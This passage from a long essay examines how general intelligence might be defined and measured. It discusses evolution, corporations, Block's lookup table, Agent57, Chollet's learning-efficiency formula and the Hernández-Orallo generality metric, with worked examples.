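Unlike any single microbe, evolution has produced solutions in many domains, including hives, dams, echolocation and the human brain. No individual engineer can match this list. Yudkowsky agrees that evolution works across domains, because selection can act on any chain of causes that leads from genes to reproduction. But he considers it extremely unintelligent, since it needs millions of real trials, most of which a biologist could rule out by thinking. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, he claims that human engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments would make products overwhelmingly superior to living things. Nobody can test this, though engineers went from the first powered aeroplane to the Moon in 66 years.

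A defender of evolution could reply that it has improved its own methods, for example through sexual reproduction and mutation rates that rise under stress. These speed up the search, but it is still trial and error. It is also hard to identify an agent doing the searching. Natural selection makes foxes better at catching rabbits and rabbits better at escaping foxes, so evolution as a whole has no consistent goal. Within each species, its results tend to serve reproduction and little else. Breeders can direct selection towards other goals, such as higher milk yields, but those goals come from the breeders.

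Markets outperform most individuals at setting prices. Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Corporations vs. superintelligences* describes the share prices of large companies as efficient, which roughly means that nobody can predictably improve on them. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, do something similar for events whose outcome soon becomes known. But engineers, not markets, design turbines, and they work for firms that hope to sell them. Buyers and sellers have conflicting goals, and the market has no goal of its own. Even the quality of its prices depends on its participants, and Yudkowsky points out that a society with stupid hedge funds will have stupid valuations.

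### Corporations

Corporations are more plausible agents, because they make plans, sign contracts and own property. *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?*, a video by the AI safety educator Robert Miles, describes the view that corporations are already superintelligent agents, since they outperform individuals across a range of cognitive tasks and pursue goals such as profit.

Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, argues that a large corporation is an agent distinct from its members. It gathers information, draws conclusions through its business procedures and acts on them. His main example is Apple's dismissal of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which he thinks would have been impossible if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent. He compares the office politics behind that decision to the way neurons compete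 until a brain settles on one response. The example shows that Apple was not identical to Jobs, but it doesn't show that Apple was a single agent, since a group of friends can also drop a member and few people would call the group an agent.

Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that corporations are not superintelligent. They do best at work that many people can share, so Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. Their advantage is much smaller on tasks that are hard to divide. He imagines a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010. It probably could not play much better than its strongest player, so it would lose to the world champion. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a large crowd that voted on its moves. Adding staff does not make anyone think faster, and a company's strategy is often worse than what its cleverest employee could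 suggest.

Yudkowsky also doubts that corporations act consistently as single agents. An executive may turn down a profitable plan for fear of prosecution. For example, a company might gain if its managers had a rival's chief executive murdered, but the managers would run most of the legal risk. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* says that corporations are superintelligent only in a limited sense. They come closest to collective superintelligence, one of the forms that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes, but he reserves that term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than any existing human group.

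These arguments concern superintelligence, but a system can be generally intelligent without being superintelligent. The Arbital article accepts that corporations can use general intelligence, because their members have it. A corporation would refute the environment criterion only if it met the criterion but clearly lacked general intelligence, and it is not clear that any corporation lacks it. Kuipers comes closest to supplying such a case when he writes that corporations have no imagination, unlike Jobs, who could picture products that did not yet exist. But Jobs did much of his imagining as part of Apple, so whether Apple had an imagination depends on whether its staff count as part of it.

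It is also doubtful that corporations meet the criterion. Whether they win in most environments depends on how many environments involve work that people can divide. Comparing Boeing with one engineer also pits thousands of people against one, and the same number of people organised differently might do just as well.

### Wealth and weapons

Money can create a similar mismatch between two people. A dull man with a billion dollars can beat cleverer people at litigation, farming, building and sailing by hiring the best people in each field. He would have this advantage in almost any country since 1900, which is a wide range of environments, even though his dollars would have been useless in 1200. Weapons have a similar effect, since a fool with a rifle will beat an unarmed mathematician in any dispute he is willing to settle by force. Such advantages matter more for defeating humans in a shared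 environment than for the other two ways of outcompeting them.

In Legg and Hutter's setting, money is part of the environment's state, and the agent is only a rule for choosing actions. Every agent that enters a given environment therefore starts with the same amount of money. The dull rich man's rule would do well in an environment that starts with a billion dollars, but a clever pauper's rule would usually do better, both there and in an environment that starts with ten dollars. The formula therefore measures how well agents do when they start with the same resources.

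An agent is harder to separate from its resources when it has a body. A person's strength and charm depend on the body, but so does their intelligence. Charm might belong to the agent, since someone could write a program with built-in social skills, but it makes no sense to call a program muscular. General usefulness doesn't distinguish intelligence from resources either, because factual knowledge usually counts as part of intelligence, yet knowing the birthdays of US presidents helps in far fewer situations than having a billion dollars.

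Swapping resources between agents often shows whether an advantage comes from those resources. If the dull man and the pauper exchanged bank accounts and the pauper then won everywhere, the money would explain the earlier results. It is much harder to swap the resources an agent uses to think. Legg and Hutter's formula ignores these resources, so AIXI gets the highest score despite being impractical.

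### Dividing success by resources

In his October 2008 blog post *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, Yudkowsky proposed measuring intelligence as an agent's optimization power divided by the resources it uses, and required the agent to be effective across many domains. Optimization power is the agent's ability to bring about outcomes that rank high in its own preferences. Yudkowsky measures it in bits, according to how rare such good outcomes are. If only one possible outcome in 1,024 is at least as good as the one the agent achieves, the agent has exerted ten bits of optimization power, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰.

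Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded, adopted this idea. He reasoned that if two agents can shape the world equally well, the one that needs much less computing time is doing so more intelligently. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) offers an "imprecise but useful" working definition along these lines. The definition avoids the notion of human-level intelligence, which AI researchers including Pat Hayes and Alan Bundy had dismissed as meaningless or ill-formed.

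This definition handles most of the earlier cases. Microbes do not meet it because they do not work across domains. Evolution does work across domains, but it takes billions of years and vast numbers of organisms. Boeing's airliner would count for less when divided by the thousands of people who worked on it, and the dull man's victories would count for less when divided by what he spent.

Yudkowsky noticed a problem with the division itself. In one of his examples, one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. They have the same ratio of bits to operations, but he doubts that they are equally well designed. If each operation tested one random candidate, a trillion guesses would typically find an outcome worth about 40 bits, so the first mind may be no better than chance. Doubling the number of guesses would add only one bit,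 and reaching 80 bits would take about a trillion trillion guesses.

A ratio also favours systems that use very little computing power. Suppose a program on a phone reasons like a seven-year-old, and a program on a supercomputer reasons like an eight-year-old but uses a thousand times as much computing power. The phone program would get a much higher score, though most people would call the supercomputer program more intelligent.

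Optimization power does not always match difficulty. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* described two tasks that each involve writing ten million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two sequences qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization, yet a few lines of code can achieve it. In the second, the digits must form a music file that sounds pleasant. Far more sequences qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, although the task seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because people see the short solution at once, and that a searcher guessing blindly would find it harder than the second.

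It is also unclear which resources to count and how to add them up. An agent might use time, memory, electricity and the help of others, which have no common unit. Market prices would supply one, but they couldn't be used to judge how intelligently the market itself uses resources. Information is especially difficult to measure, because a second copy of a file is worth almost nothing. If someone writes an essay by drawing on a thousand memories, it is hard to say how much of any resource they have used. One could also count the effort that went into designing the agent, as a summary of Yudkowsky's proposal suggests, but for humans that would include billions of years of evolution.

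The economist Robin Hanson objected that dividing by total resources makes little sense. He suggested a production function instead, which describes how a system's output on each task depends on each of its inputs. Yudkowsky replied that this would not help much with an unfamiliar mind, because an observer would first have to know what the mind was trying to produce. But he conceded that the division was "handwaving" and that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources.

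A partial ordering would often be enough for the environment criterion, which requires only that a machine outcompete humans. A machine that did better than humans in nearly every environment with the same time, energy and help would meet the criterion, however those resources were weighted. But a partial ordering can't rank the two when the machine uses less of one resource and more of another, for example if it does an engineer's month of work in an hour but uses as much electricity as a small town.

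## Lookup tables, game-playing programs and the ability to learn

Dividing success by resources penalises systems that win through sheer effort, but it can leave out work done earlier. A printed multiplication table gives answers with almost no further work because its compilers have already done the multiplying. A machine could beat humans in many environments in the same way, using answers supplied by its designers or by years of training. Unlike a virus, it could pursue many different goals, so the changes to the definition that exclude microbes would not exclude it.

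### Block's table of conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used an extreme case to argue against the view that a system is intelligent, at least in conversation, if it can reply sensibly to any series of remarks. He imagined an hour-long typed test. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so a huge, well-funded team could in principle list every one in which the second speaker's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write down what one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say.

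The machine stores this list. When the tester types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the tester's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences so far, picks one at random and types its fourth. It can continue like this for the whole hour.

The machine talks as sensibly as Aunt Bertha, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who looks like a genius until someone discovers his method.

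Block rejects the objection that this would make every machine's intelligence belong to its programmers. If engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its later successes would be its own, just as a child's successes belong to the child and not the parents. He also doesn't require machines to think as humans do, and he would call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked on quite different principles. He only rules out certain ways of producing the right behaviour, such as looking up a stored reply.

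Block extends the argument from conversation to behaviour in general. Senses with finite resolution can deliver only a finite number of different inputs in a given time, so a list could pair every possible sequence of inputs with a suitable action. A robot with this list would act as intelligently as a person in every situation. This is a problem for the environment criterion because Legg and Hutter define an agent as a rule that links histories to actions, and a big enough table is such a rule. Over any fixed number of cycles, a table could copy AIXI's choices and receive the same rewards.

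No such table could exist in practice. Block uses an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words and arbitrarily assumes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. A machine could store less by using a branching tree, with a single reply to each remark the tester might make, but 50 remarks from the tester would still require about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. By the sixth exchange the tree would already need 10⁹⁰ branches, more than the number of particles in the observable universe, which physicists usually put at around 10⁸⁰.

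Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents claim to say what intelligence is, and one possible counterexample would refute such a claim. He also suggests ways to shrink the table, such as limiting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English or letting the machine ramble as bored people do, but he admits that these only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

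His reply works against defining general intelligence as success in many environments, but it is much weaker against using that success as evidence. A complete table is physically impossible, so any real machine that converses sensibly for an hour must be generating its replies from something vastly smaller than a list of conversations. Success in many environments can therefore be good evidence of general intelligence even if general intelligence consists of something else.

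Some AI researchers would build this point into the definition. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. One could then define intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without such an explosion. Block answers that this concedes his main point, since it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the system. He also thinks the condition is too weak if a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, because some version of his table might qualify. If the system has to avoid the explosion altogether, he thinks the condition is too strong, because human brains may also only postpone it, and humans might then not qualify.

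He adds the example of a machine that predicts what a person will type by calculating the path of every particle in that person's body. It needs no exponential search, yet he thinks it would not be intelligent. This example is less convincing than the table, because a simulation that detailed would reproduce every step of the person's thinking, including any learning, while the table reproduces only the results.

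### Fifty-seven Atari games

A lookup table covering every possible conversation would have to be impossibly large, but a short list of environments is much easier to cover. For years, AI researchers used 57 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s, to test whether one learning program could handle many kinds of tasks. The games were varied, and their makers had no stake in AI research. By 2019, the best programs beat a human benchmark on just over 50 of the games but often learned almost nothing in the rest.

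*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot et al., 2020) presented the first program to beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games. The last games to be beaten were hard for different reasons. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first point, so a program that repeats whatever has already earned points makes no progress. In Skiing, each missed gate adds five seconds to the time, but the reward comes only at the end of the run, so a program has to work out which of its many earlier moves caused a bad result.

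Agent57, built by the AI company DeepMind, learns 32 policies for each game. Some get a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations and plan only a short way ahead. Others are rewarded only for points and plan much further ahead. A controller keeps track of which policies have scored well recently and uses those more often. In Skiing it soon settles on the policies that plan far ahead, while in some other games it starts with the exploratory ones and switches later.

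Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues found that Agent57 passed the human score in 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion for Skiing. That is about 41 years of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second. The human testers had two hours to practise. AI Impacts doubts in *Atari early* that they were top players, because higher scores for some of the games are easy to find online. Agent57 also played only 57 of several hundred Atari games.

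Agent57 also had to start again with each game. MIT Technology Review pointed out that it could learn any of the 57 but not all of them at once. The name "Agent57" can therefore refer to either the learning procedure or the neural networks it produced. The procedure was the same for every game, but it produced a separate network for each, and the network that had mastered Skiing was as narrow as Deep Blue. The procedure was broader, but it could not play any game well until it had trained on it.

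Later agents have overcome this limitation. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes Gato, a single network from 2022 that played Atari games, controlled robots and handled language. Also in 2022, researchers trained one model on 41 Atari games, then adapted it to five others with some further training. *NitroGen* (2026) describes a model trained on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. On games it had not seen, its success rate was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of models trained from scratch. *Game-TARS* (2025) reports that its model achieved near-human or better scores in most of the unfamiliar browser games tested, though these scores were the best of at least five runs and the developers paused the games while the model computed its moves.

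A single network that plays 1,000 games is not necessarily general, because it could contain a separate specialism for each game. The survey describes mastering one game and transferring to another as "separate achievements", and only new games can test transfer.

### Specialists with a switch

One could build a crude multi-game player by combining Agent57's 57 trained networks with a small program that recognised the title screen and switched to the right network. It would beat the human benchmark in all 57 games but would have no suitable network for a 58th. Adding more specialised networks would extend the list of things it could do, perhaps until it beat people at nearly everything they had thought to test.

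A bundle of separate programs can fail at tasks that combine skills it has mastered. A bundle containing a chess program and a French translator could not explain in French why a player should have moved the bishop, because neither program can both analyze the position and put the analysis into words. Similarly, putting a bee's instincts beside a beaver's would not produce a dam with honeycomb bracing.

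Having specialised parts does not rule out general intelligence, however. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky thought the human mind was itself a large collection of special-purpose programs. Even if he was wrong about humans, a bundle of such programs might become general if it could add new ones to itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) describes a system of many AI services, such as translation, aircraft design and theorem proving. One of the services is developing new services. He argues that general intelligence requires an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and that a system of services can have this ability even if no single part is general.

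Drexler points out that a system can develop a capability without changing itself. When a person learns to translate, the same brain does the learning and the translating. An AI development service could instead build a separate translation program and remain unchanged. Drexler therefore distinguishes learning from competence, which are hard to separate in humans. We use the word "intelligent" both for a child who learns quickly and for an expert who solves hard problems.

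If the 57-game bundle also included Agent57's learning procedure, and used it whenever the switch failed to recognise a game, the bundle could learn new games. It would then be only as general as that procedure. It still could not learn to converse in French, because the procedure needs a score to learn from and conversation does not provide one. It might also need years of simulated play to become competent at a new game.

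A system's generality is harder to judge when humans help it. If engineers have to choose the training data, fix the errors and decide when the new service is ready, much of the generality comes from them, just as much of a corporation's comes from its staff. Drexler expected AI to increasingly take over this work. Since 2019, developers have tended to train one large model for many kinds of task rather than a separate model for each, but some of these models now build specialists as well. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026), a "writer" receives a game's source code, but no solver or notes on strategy, and has to produce a small player that can handle new levels of the game. Each player is a specialist, but the writer has to produce one for each of 20 families of unpublished games, so it needs to be more general than the players.

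### Chollet's measure of learning

The usual fix is to define general intelligence as the ability to learn, and to treat stored skill as only a product of that ability. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* develops this idea in most detail. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it. Chollet argues that this inference fails for machines, because developers can produce as much skill as they like by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. He concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is itself to learn many other tasks.

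Chollet distinguishes an intelligent system from the "skill programs" it produces. Agent57's learning procedure would be an intelligent system, and its network for Skiing would be a skill program. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a scope of tasks, taking account of the system's priors, its experience and the generalization difficulty of the tasks.

The scope is the set of relevant tasks that the system can learn to do well enough. Chollet would choose tasks that matter to humans. No learner is best at every possible task, because every learner has to make assumptions about its data, and an assumption that helps with one task can mislead it on another. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues on similar grounds that "general learning" has no definite meaning until one specifies which tasks the learner is likely to face.

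Priors measure how much of a solution a system has before training. Chollet takes the shortest program that performs the task at the required level and measures the fraction of it that the initial system supplies. A built-in book of chess openings gives a program high priors for chess but adds almost nothing to its priors for backgammon. A system is therefore penalized little for knowledge that is irrelevant to the task.

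Experience is the information the system receives in training that is both relevant and new to it, measured on the same scale. Random noise does not count, and neither does information the system has already absorbed. Information it failed to absorb counts again the next time it receives it.

Generalization difficulty is the fraction of the solution that remains to be found, given the initial system and the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training. It is zero when that program keeps working after training. Suppose the training data label the number −0.75 "false" and 0.15 "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is to answer "true" for anything above zero. If the correct label for −0.1 is "true", this rule fails, but a longer program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right.

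For each task, Chollet's score is

ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E)

Here θ is the required level of skill, ω is the value placed on reaching it, and GD, P and E stand for generalization difficulty, priors and experience. The sum covers every course of training C that brings the system to the required level and weights each by its probability p(C), so a system that often fails to learn scores lower. The system's intelligence is its average score over all the tasks in the scope. Like universal intelligence, this is impossible to calculate exactly, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity.

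For a simple example, suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. Two learners both start with 200 of those bits. The training contains another 300, which leaves 500 for them to work out. The quick learner absorbs the training at once. The slow learner misses much of it and needs to hear the lessons again, so its experience adds up to 800 bits. A third system, the ready-made expert, starts with 950 bits, learns 20 in training and has to work out only 30. All three end up with the same skill. If ω and θ are both 1 and success is certain, their scores are:

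| | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Ready-made expert | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Two Atari-playing programs have reached similar skill at a game after very different amounts of practice. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) compares Agent57 with a later agent, MEME. In the game Atlantis, Agent57 averaged 1.51 million points after 90 billion frames, while MEME averaged 1.54 million after 200 million frames, 1/450 as many. Agent57 did need much of that practice, since it was still averaging about 45,000 points after a billion frames.

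However, the number of frames is only a rough measure of experience in Chollet's sense. In Boxing, the two agents also finished with almost the same score, at 99.93 and 99.77, but Agent57 had already reached 97.92 after a billion frames. It learned little from the other 89 billion, so most of those frames would hardly count as experience. In Alien, Agent57 averaged about 253,000 points after 90 billion frames and MEME about 41,000 after 200 million. Because the agents reached different levels of skill, these figures cannot show which learned more efficiently. *On the Measure of Intelligence* recommends that comparisons between systems, including those between machines and humans, use a shared scope, a fixed level of skill that both can reach, and systems with similar priors.

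Suppose a tester spends half an hour teaching Block's table a newly invented card game. The programmers have already listed every such lesson and a good pupil's response to it, so the machine will go on to play well. A test of behaviour alone could not distinguish it from a machine that had learned the game. In Chollet's formula, however, its priors are close to 1 and its generalization difficulty is close to 0, so it scores almost zero. A fixed collection of specialist programs scores badly for the same reason, at least on the tasks it already handles.

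Chollet does not claim to have found the one true definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. Learning quickly also differs in practice from becoming good at something. A machine that learned chess from ten games but never got beyond the level of a club player would be an impressive learner, but it would still lose to grandmasters. The environment criterion therefore has to require both learning and success.

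### Adapting with limited resources

Another group of definitions also puts learning first but considers different constraints. *On the universal definition of intelligence* quotes Wang's view that intelligence is the capacity to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains that such a system has limited memory and processing time, must respond in real time, and faces tasks that its designers do not know in advance. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports a closely related definition by Xu (2024), in which an AGI is a computer that adapts to an open environment with limited computational resources and satisfies certain principles.

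Xu's definition excludes Block's table because its memory would have to be larger than the universe. It excludes the 57-game bundle because the designers chose all the tasks. It also excludes AIXI, which needs unlimited computing power. Xu treats working with limited computation as part of intelligence, whereas Chollet's formula counts only information. A machine that learned a language from ten sentences would therefore score well on Chollet's formula even if it needed a continent of data centres to do so. Chollet says that his measure could be extended to account for computation, energy, time or risk, but he leaves them out of the formula.

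However, a system can adapt well and still perform poorly. A robot with a weak processor might make excellent use of the little it knew and still lose to people at everything. It could satisfy Xu's definition, depending on his further principles, but fail the environment criterion. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) is stricter, requiring an AGI to adapt at least as generally as a human scientist, who can plan and carry out useful experiments. This sets the threshold at human learning, whereas the environment criterion sets it at human performance.

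### A system that already knows almost everything

The hardest case for requiring the ability to learn is a hypothetical machine that knows every trade, science and language as of today but retains nothing it encounters afterwards. It hardly needs to learn, since it already outperforms humans in nearly every environment anyone can think of. Like the ready-made expert in the table, it would score close to zero on Chollet's formula. Wang's definition would not obviously apply, since the machine seldom operates with insufficient knowledge.

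It seems odd to deny that such a machine is generally intelligent. Drexler describes a human expert who solves problems brilliantly but can no longer form long-term memories, perhaps because of a drug. We would still call her intelligent, and the fact that she learned her subject in the past doesn't explain this judgement very well. If a surgeon had somehow copied her entire brain from someone else's, she would solve problems just as brilliantly and we would probably judge her the same way.

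A better explanation is that she can still deal with problems she has never met. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to the shops and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on the routes she knows, but Beth can drive anywhere in town, avoid the rush-hour traffic and perhaps even design the streets of another town. The supplement concludes "don't ask how much something knows. Ask how much it learns", though it admits that nobody yet has a mature formal theory of generality.

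The example supports a slightly different conclusion, that the two women differ in the form of their knowledge. Both have learned something and now rely on stored knowledge, but if neither ever learned anything again, only Beth could find an address she had never visited. A town with 100 addresses has 9,900 routes from one address to another, but one map is enough to work them all out. Block's table is like Alice's list, extended to every journey anyone could make.

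The machine that knows almost everything could therefore be just a very large bundle of stored answers, which fails on any question outside its store. But if it knows general principles and can apply them to unfamiliar cases, it is more like Drexler's expert, and it is reasonable to call it generally intelligent even though it retains nothing new after a task. It would still have to remember new information during the task, because a negotiator who forgot each offer as soon as she heard the next would do badly, however much she knew about negotiation.

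Because the machine could not retain anything new, it would lose to humans in more and more environments over time unless people updated it. A machine that knew everything in 1900 and then stopped learning could not have repaired a transistor radio in 1960 from the manuals in its memory. It might have worked out from scratch how the radio functioned, but it would have had to do so again with every radio.

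The most useful form of the repair for testing is to choose environments that neither the system nor its developers have seen, as Chollet recommends. A machine can then succeed by learning quickly or by applying general principles it already has, but stored answers to old tasks will not help it much. Nobody needs to look inside the machine to run the test. The test cannot detect Block's table, which would also contain answers for the new environments, but no physical machine could store the whole table.

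## Measuring breadth separately from strength

A machine could do well on average in new environments and still do very badly in many of them. Legg and Hutter's weighted total can hide this, and so can a plain average of test results. Multiplying scores instead of adding them reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a blog post from 2014, Stuart Armstrong imagined minds with three abilities, social, spatial and scientific, each on a scale from 0 to 100. He defined a mind's power as the product of its three scores, because he assumed that a more general rival would overpower any mind that was very weak in one area. He then compared three minds:

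| Social | Spatial | Scientific | Sum | Power (product) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 45 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 110 | 2,500 |

The lopsided mind at the bottom has two and a half times the power of the balanced one at the top, although it is only half as good at two of the three abilities. If all three minds took equal effort to build, anyone who wanted power would build the lopsided one.

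A balanced mind whose scores also added up to 110 would have a power of about 49,000, so multiplying the scores does reward balance. The lopsided mind beats the balanced one in Armstrong's example only because he supposes that 90 extra points of social ability are no harder to add than five points in each of the other two abilities. He suggested that high social ability might be fairly easy to build in a specialised form that any improvement in spatial ability would disrupt. Merging specialists might also reduce their power. A combination of (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) might yield only (21, 21, 5), which has a power of 2,205, less than either had alone.

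Wei Dai, a commenter, replied that if specialists had such an advantage, evolution should already have filled the niches with them. Instead, humans took up chemical engineering and programming before any specialised creature evolved to do either. Armstrong doubted that evolution was a good guide to AI, and nobody knows what resources these abilities would require. But the model shows that a mind can be powerful without being broad. Wei Dai thought that the lopsided mind would be very good at taking control of human societies but bad at deciding what to do next.

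One could use a formula that penalises weakness more heavily. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) applied several kinds of average to scores other researchers had given OpenAI's GPT-5 in ten areas, such as mathematics, vision and working memory. The ordinary average was 58%. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the scores, was 16%, and the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more, was 0%. Fourati's own measure, which averages over a range of such formulas, gave 24%.

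Even the 16% depends on a technical choice. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, which would have made its geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced that score with a tiny positive number. A number a thousand times smaller would have halved the result to 8%. The division into ten areas also matters, because splitting mathematics into algebra, geometry and statistics would triple its weight.

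### Capability and generality

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) arrange tasks by difficulty instead of dividing them into areas. They call an agent fully general if it can do all tasks up to some level of difficulty. They compare two agents that both average 0.625 on six tasks, each with four questions. They consider the second agent more general, even though it fails two tasks completely and the first gets something right in every task. The second does consistently well on easy questions and fails as they get harder, while the first makes errors at every level of difficulty and gets every question of one type wrong.

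Their method gives each task a difficulty, h. This can come from the task itself, such as the size of a maze, or from how badly other agents do at it. An agent's success rate on tasks of difficulty h is ψ(h), and plotting this against h gives the agent's characteristic curve. Capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫₀^∞ ψ(h) dh

For an agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond, capability is simply 5. To find generality, one also needs a quantity M, which gives more weight to success at harder tasks:

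M = ∫₀^∞ h ψ(h) dh

From these come the spread, S, and the generality, Γ:

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Γ = 1/S

Among agents with the same capability, M is smallest for one that succeeds only at the easiest tasks. Then 2M equals Ψ², so the spread is zero and generality is infinite. Replacing success at an easy task with success at a harder one increases the spread and so reduces generality.

Suppose a test has ten tasks at each of ten levels of difficulty, and each level covers one unit of h. A steady agent solves every task up to level 5. A patchy agent solves half the tasks at every level. Both solve 50 tasks and have a capability of 5. For the steady agent, M is 12.5, so its spread is √(25 − 25), or 0. For the patchy agent, M is 25, so its spread is √(50 − 25), or 5. The table adds two more agents that also solve 50 tasks:

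| Agent | Tasks solved | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: all tasks at levels 1–5 | 50 | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Fading: all at levels 1–3, half at levels 4–7 | 50 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Patchy: half at every level | 50 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Top-heavy: all at levels 6–10 only | 50 | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

The patchy agent might solve every verbal task and no spatial ones. The metric penalises this even if nobody has labelled the tasks as verbal or spatial, but it can't distinguish such an agent from a careless one that gets a random half of all tasks wrong.

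The shape of the curve also helps predict how scores change when the mix of tasks changes. If the test kept only its five easiest levels, the steady agent would score 100% and the patchy one 50%. With only the five hardest, the steady agent would score 0% and the patchy one still 50%. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, recommend the metric for evaluating language models partly for this reason. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) similarly splits a weighted total such as Legg and Hutter's by difficulty, and points out that one agent may lead another at difficulty 7 but trail it at difficulty 3.

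High generality does not imply high capability. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), which introduced an earlier version of the metric, compares an agent that is perfect up to difficulty 5 with one that is perfect up to difficulty 2. Both have infinite generality, but the first is more capable.

The environment criterion therefore needs measures of both capability and generality. If a machine and a human were both fully general, the more capable one would solve every task the other could, so it would clearly outcompete the other. Voting circles among agents could not arise either. But a machine that is less than fully general can have a higher capability than humans and still lose to them at many easy tasks.

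### Results for people, animals and machines

Different tests use different units of difficulty, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also calculate a normalised generality that runs from −1 to +1. In the example, the steady agent would score +1, the patchy agent 0 and the top-heavy agent −1.

Researchers gave 496 people 23 mazes and asked them to find the route that collected the most dots in each. The average normalised generality was 0.31. About 13% scored below zero, which means that they tended to fail on the easier mazes. Some may have used a strategy that suits only certain mazes, such as staying near the middle.

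Another test compared 48 people with 12 computer programs at continuing series of letters or filling gaps in them. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet reached capabilities between 11 and 12 but were less general than most of the people. They could solve difficult series of the kind they were designed for, but failed on simple series that followed a different rule.

In a vision test, the viewer saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and then chose between two objects, such as a zebra and a dromedary. Humans had the highest capability and generality. Unlike any of the six neural networks, humans and macaques also did consistently well on the least distorted pictures.

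Ten rats had to tell a new odour from as many as 71 that they had already smelled. They got slightly worse as the number grew, with no sharp drop, and their average normalised generality was only 0.28. A rat with a fixed memory capacity would have done perfectly up to that capacity and then failed.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that humans tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time. In at least one exception, a set of simple reinforcement-learning tasks, learning programs were about as capable as people but more general. All the AI systems tested date from 2021 or earlier, so the results provide little evidence about current ones.

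The researchers also checked whether more capable agents were less general. Spearman had similarly suspected that the g factor is weaker among people of high ability. In most of the tests, capability and normalised generality were positively correlated or almost uncorrelated. The clearest exception was a correlation of −0.32 among 419 programs that classified iris flowers by species.

Those flower classifiers had an average normalised generality of 0.75, far higher than the 0.31 for people solving mazes. The metric measures how evenly an agent performs on the tasks in one test, and all the tasks in this test were about irises, so the higher score does not make the classifiers more generally intelligent than people. Deep Blue could be almost perfectly general over a set of chess problems. To support a claim of general intelligence, a test has to include many different kinds of task at each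 level of difficulty, and the metric can't be used to decide which kinds to include.

### Strange intelligence and odd failures

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that any attempt to reduce success over many goals and environments to a single number is arbitrary. It requires sorting all possible tasks into types, deciding how much each type matters and choosing a formula for combining the results. If one set of choices gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different answer.

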